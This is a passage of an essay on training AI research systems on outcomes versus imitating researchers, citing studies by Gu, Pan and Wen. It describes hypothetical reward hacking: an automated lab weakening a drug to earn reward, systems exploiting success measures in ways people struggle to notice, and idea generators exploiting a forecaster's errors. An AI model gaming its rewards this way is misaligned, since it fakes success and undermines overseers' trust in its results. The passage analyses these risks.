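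They could do this because they knew what a good score was supposed to mean. Gu and colleagues point out that code and mathematics can be checked for correctness, but research ideas have no single criterion of that kind. The microbiologist would face the same problem if she rewarded an automated laboratory whenever the fresh cells survived, because it could earn the reward by adding less of the drug.

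Imitation was supposed to avoid this danger. A system that copies honest researchers is unlikely to weaken the drug, because they wouldn't do it. Training on outcomes can lead a system to methods that no researcher would have tried. Such a system might therefore outperform people, but some of its methods may exploit the measure of success, and these may become harder for people to notice as the system gets better at finding them.

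Developers can reduce the danger by using outcomes to train a system only to give advice. The students in Pan's study chose between two directions that somebody else had described, and Wen's system learned from results it could not influence, so neither could tamper with an experiment during training. The protection weakens if developers use such a system to reward another one. Wen and colleagues propose using their forecaster to reward models that generate ideas, and those models could then learn to exploit the forecaster's mistakes, much as a model might exploit a judge trained on citations.

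Faster experiments also favour questions with quick answers. A 25-minute training run can show the benefit of an idea that helps within that time, but not of one that needs a new data set or a year of preparation.
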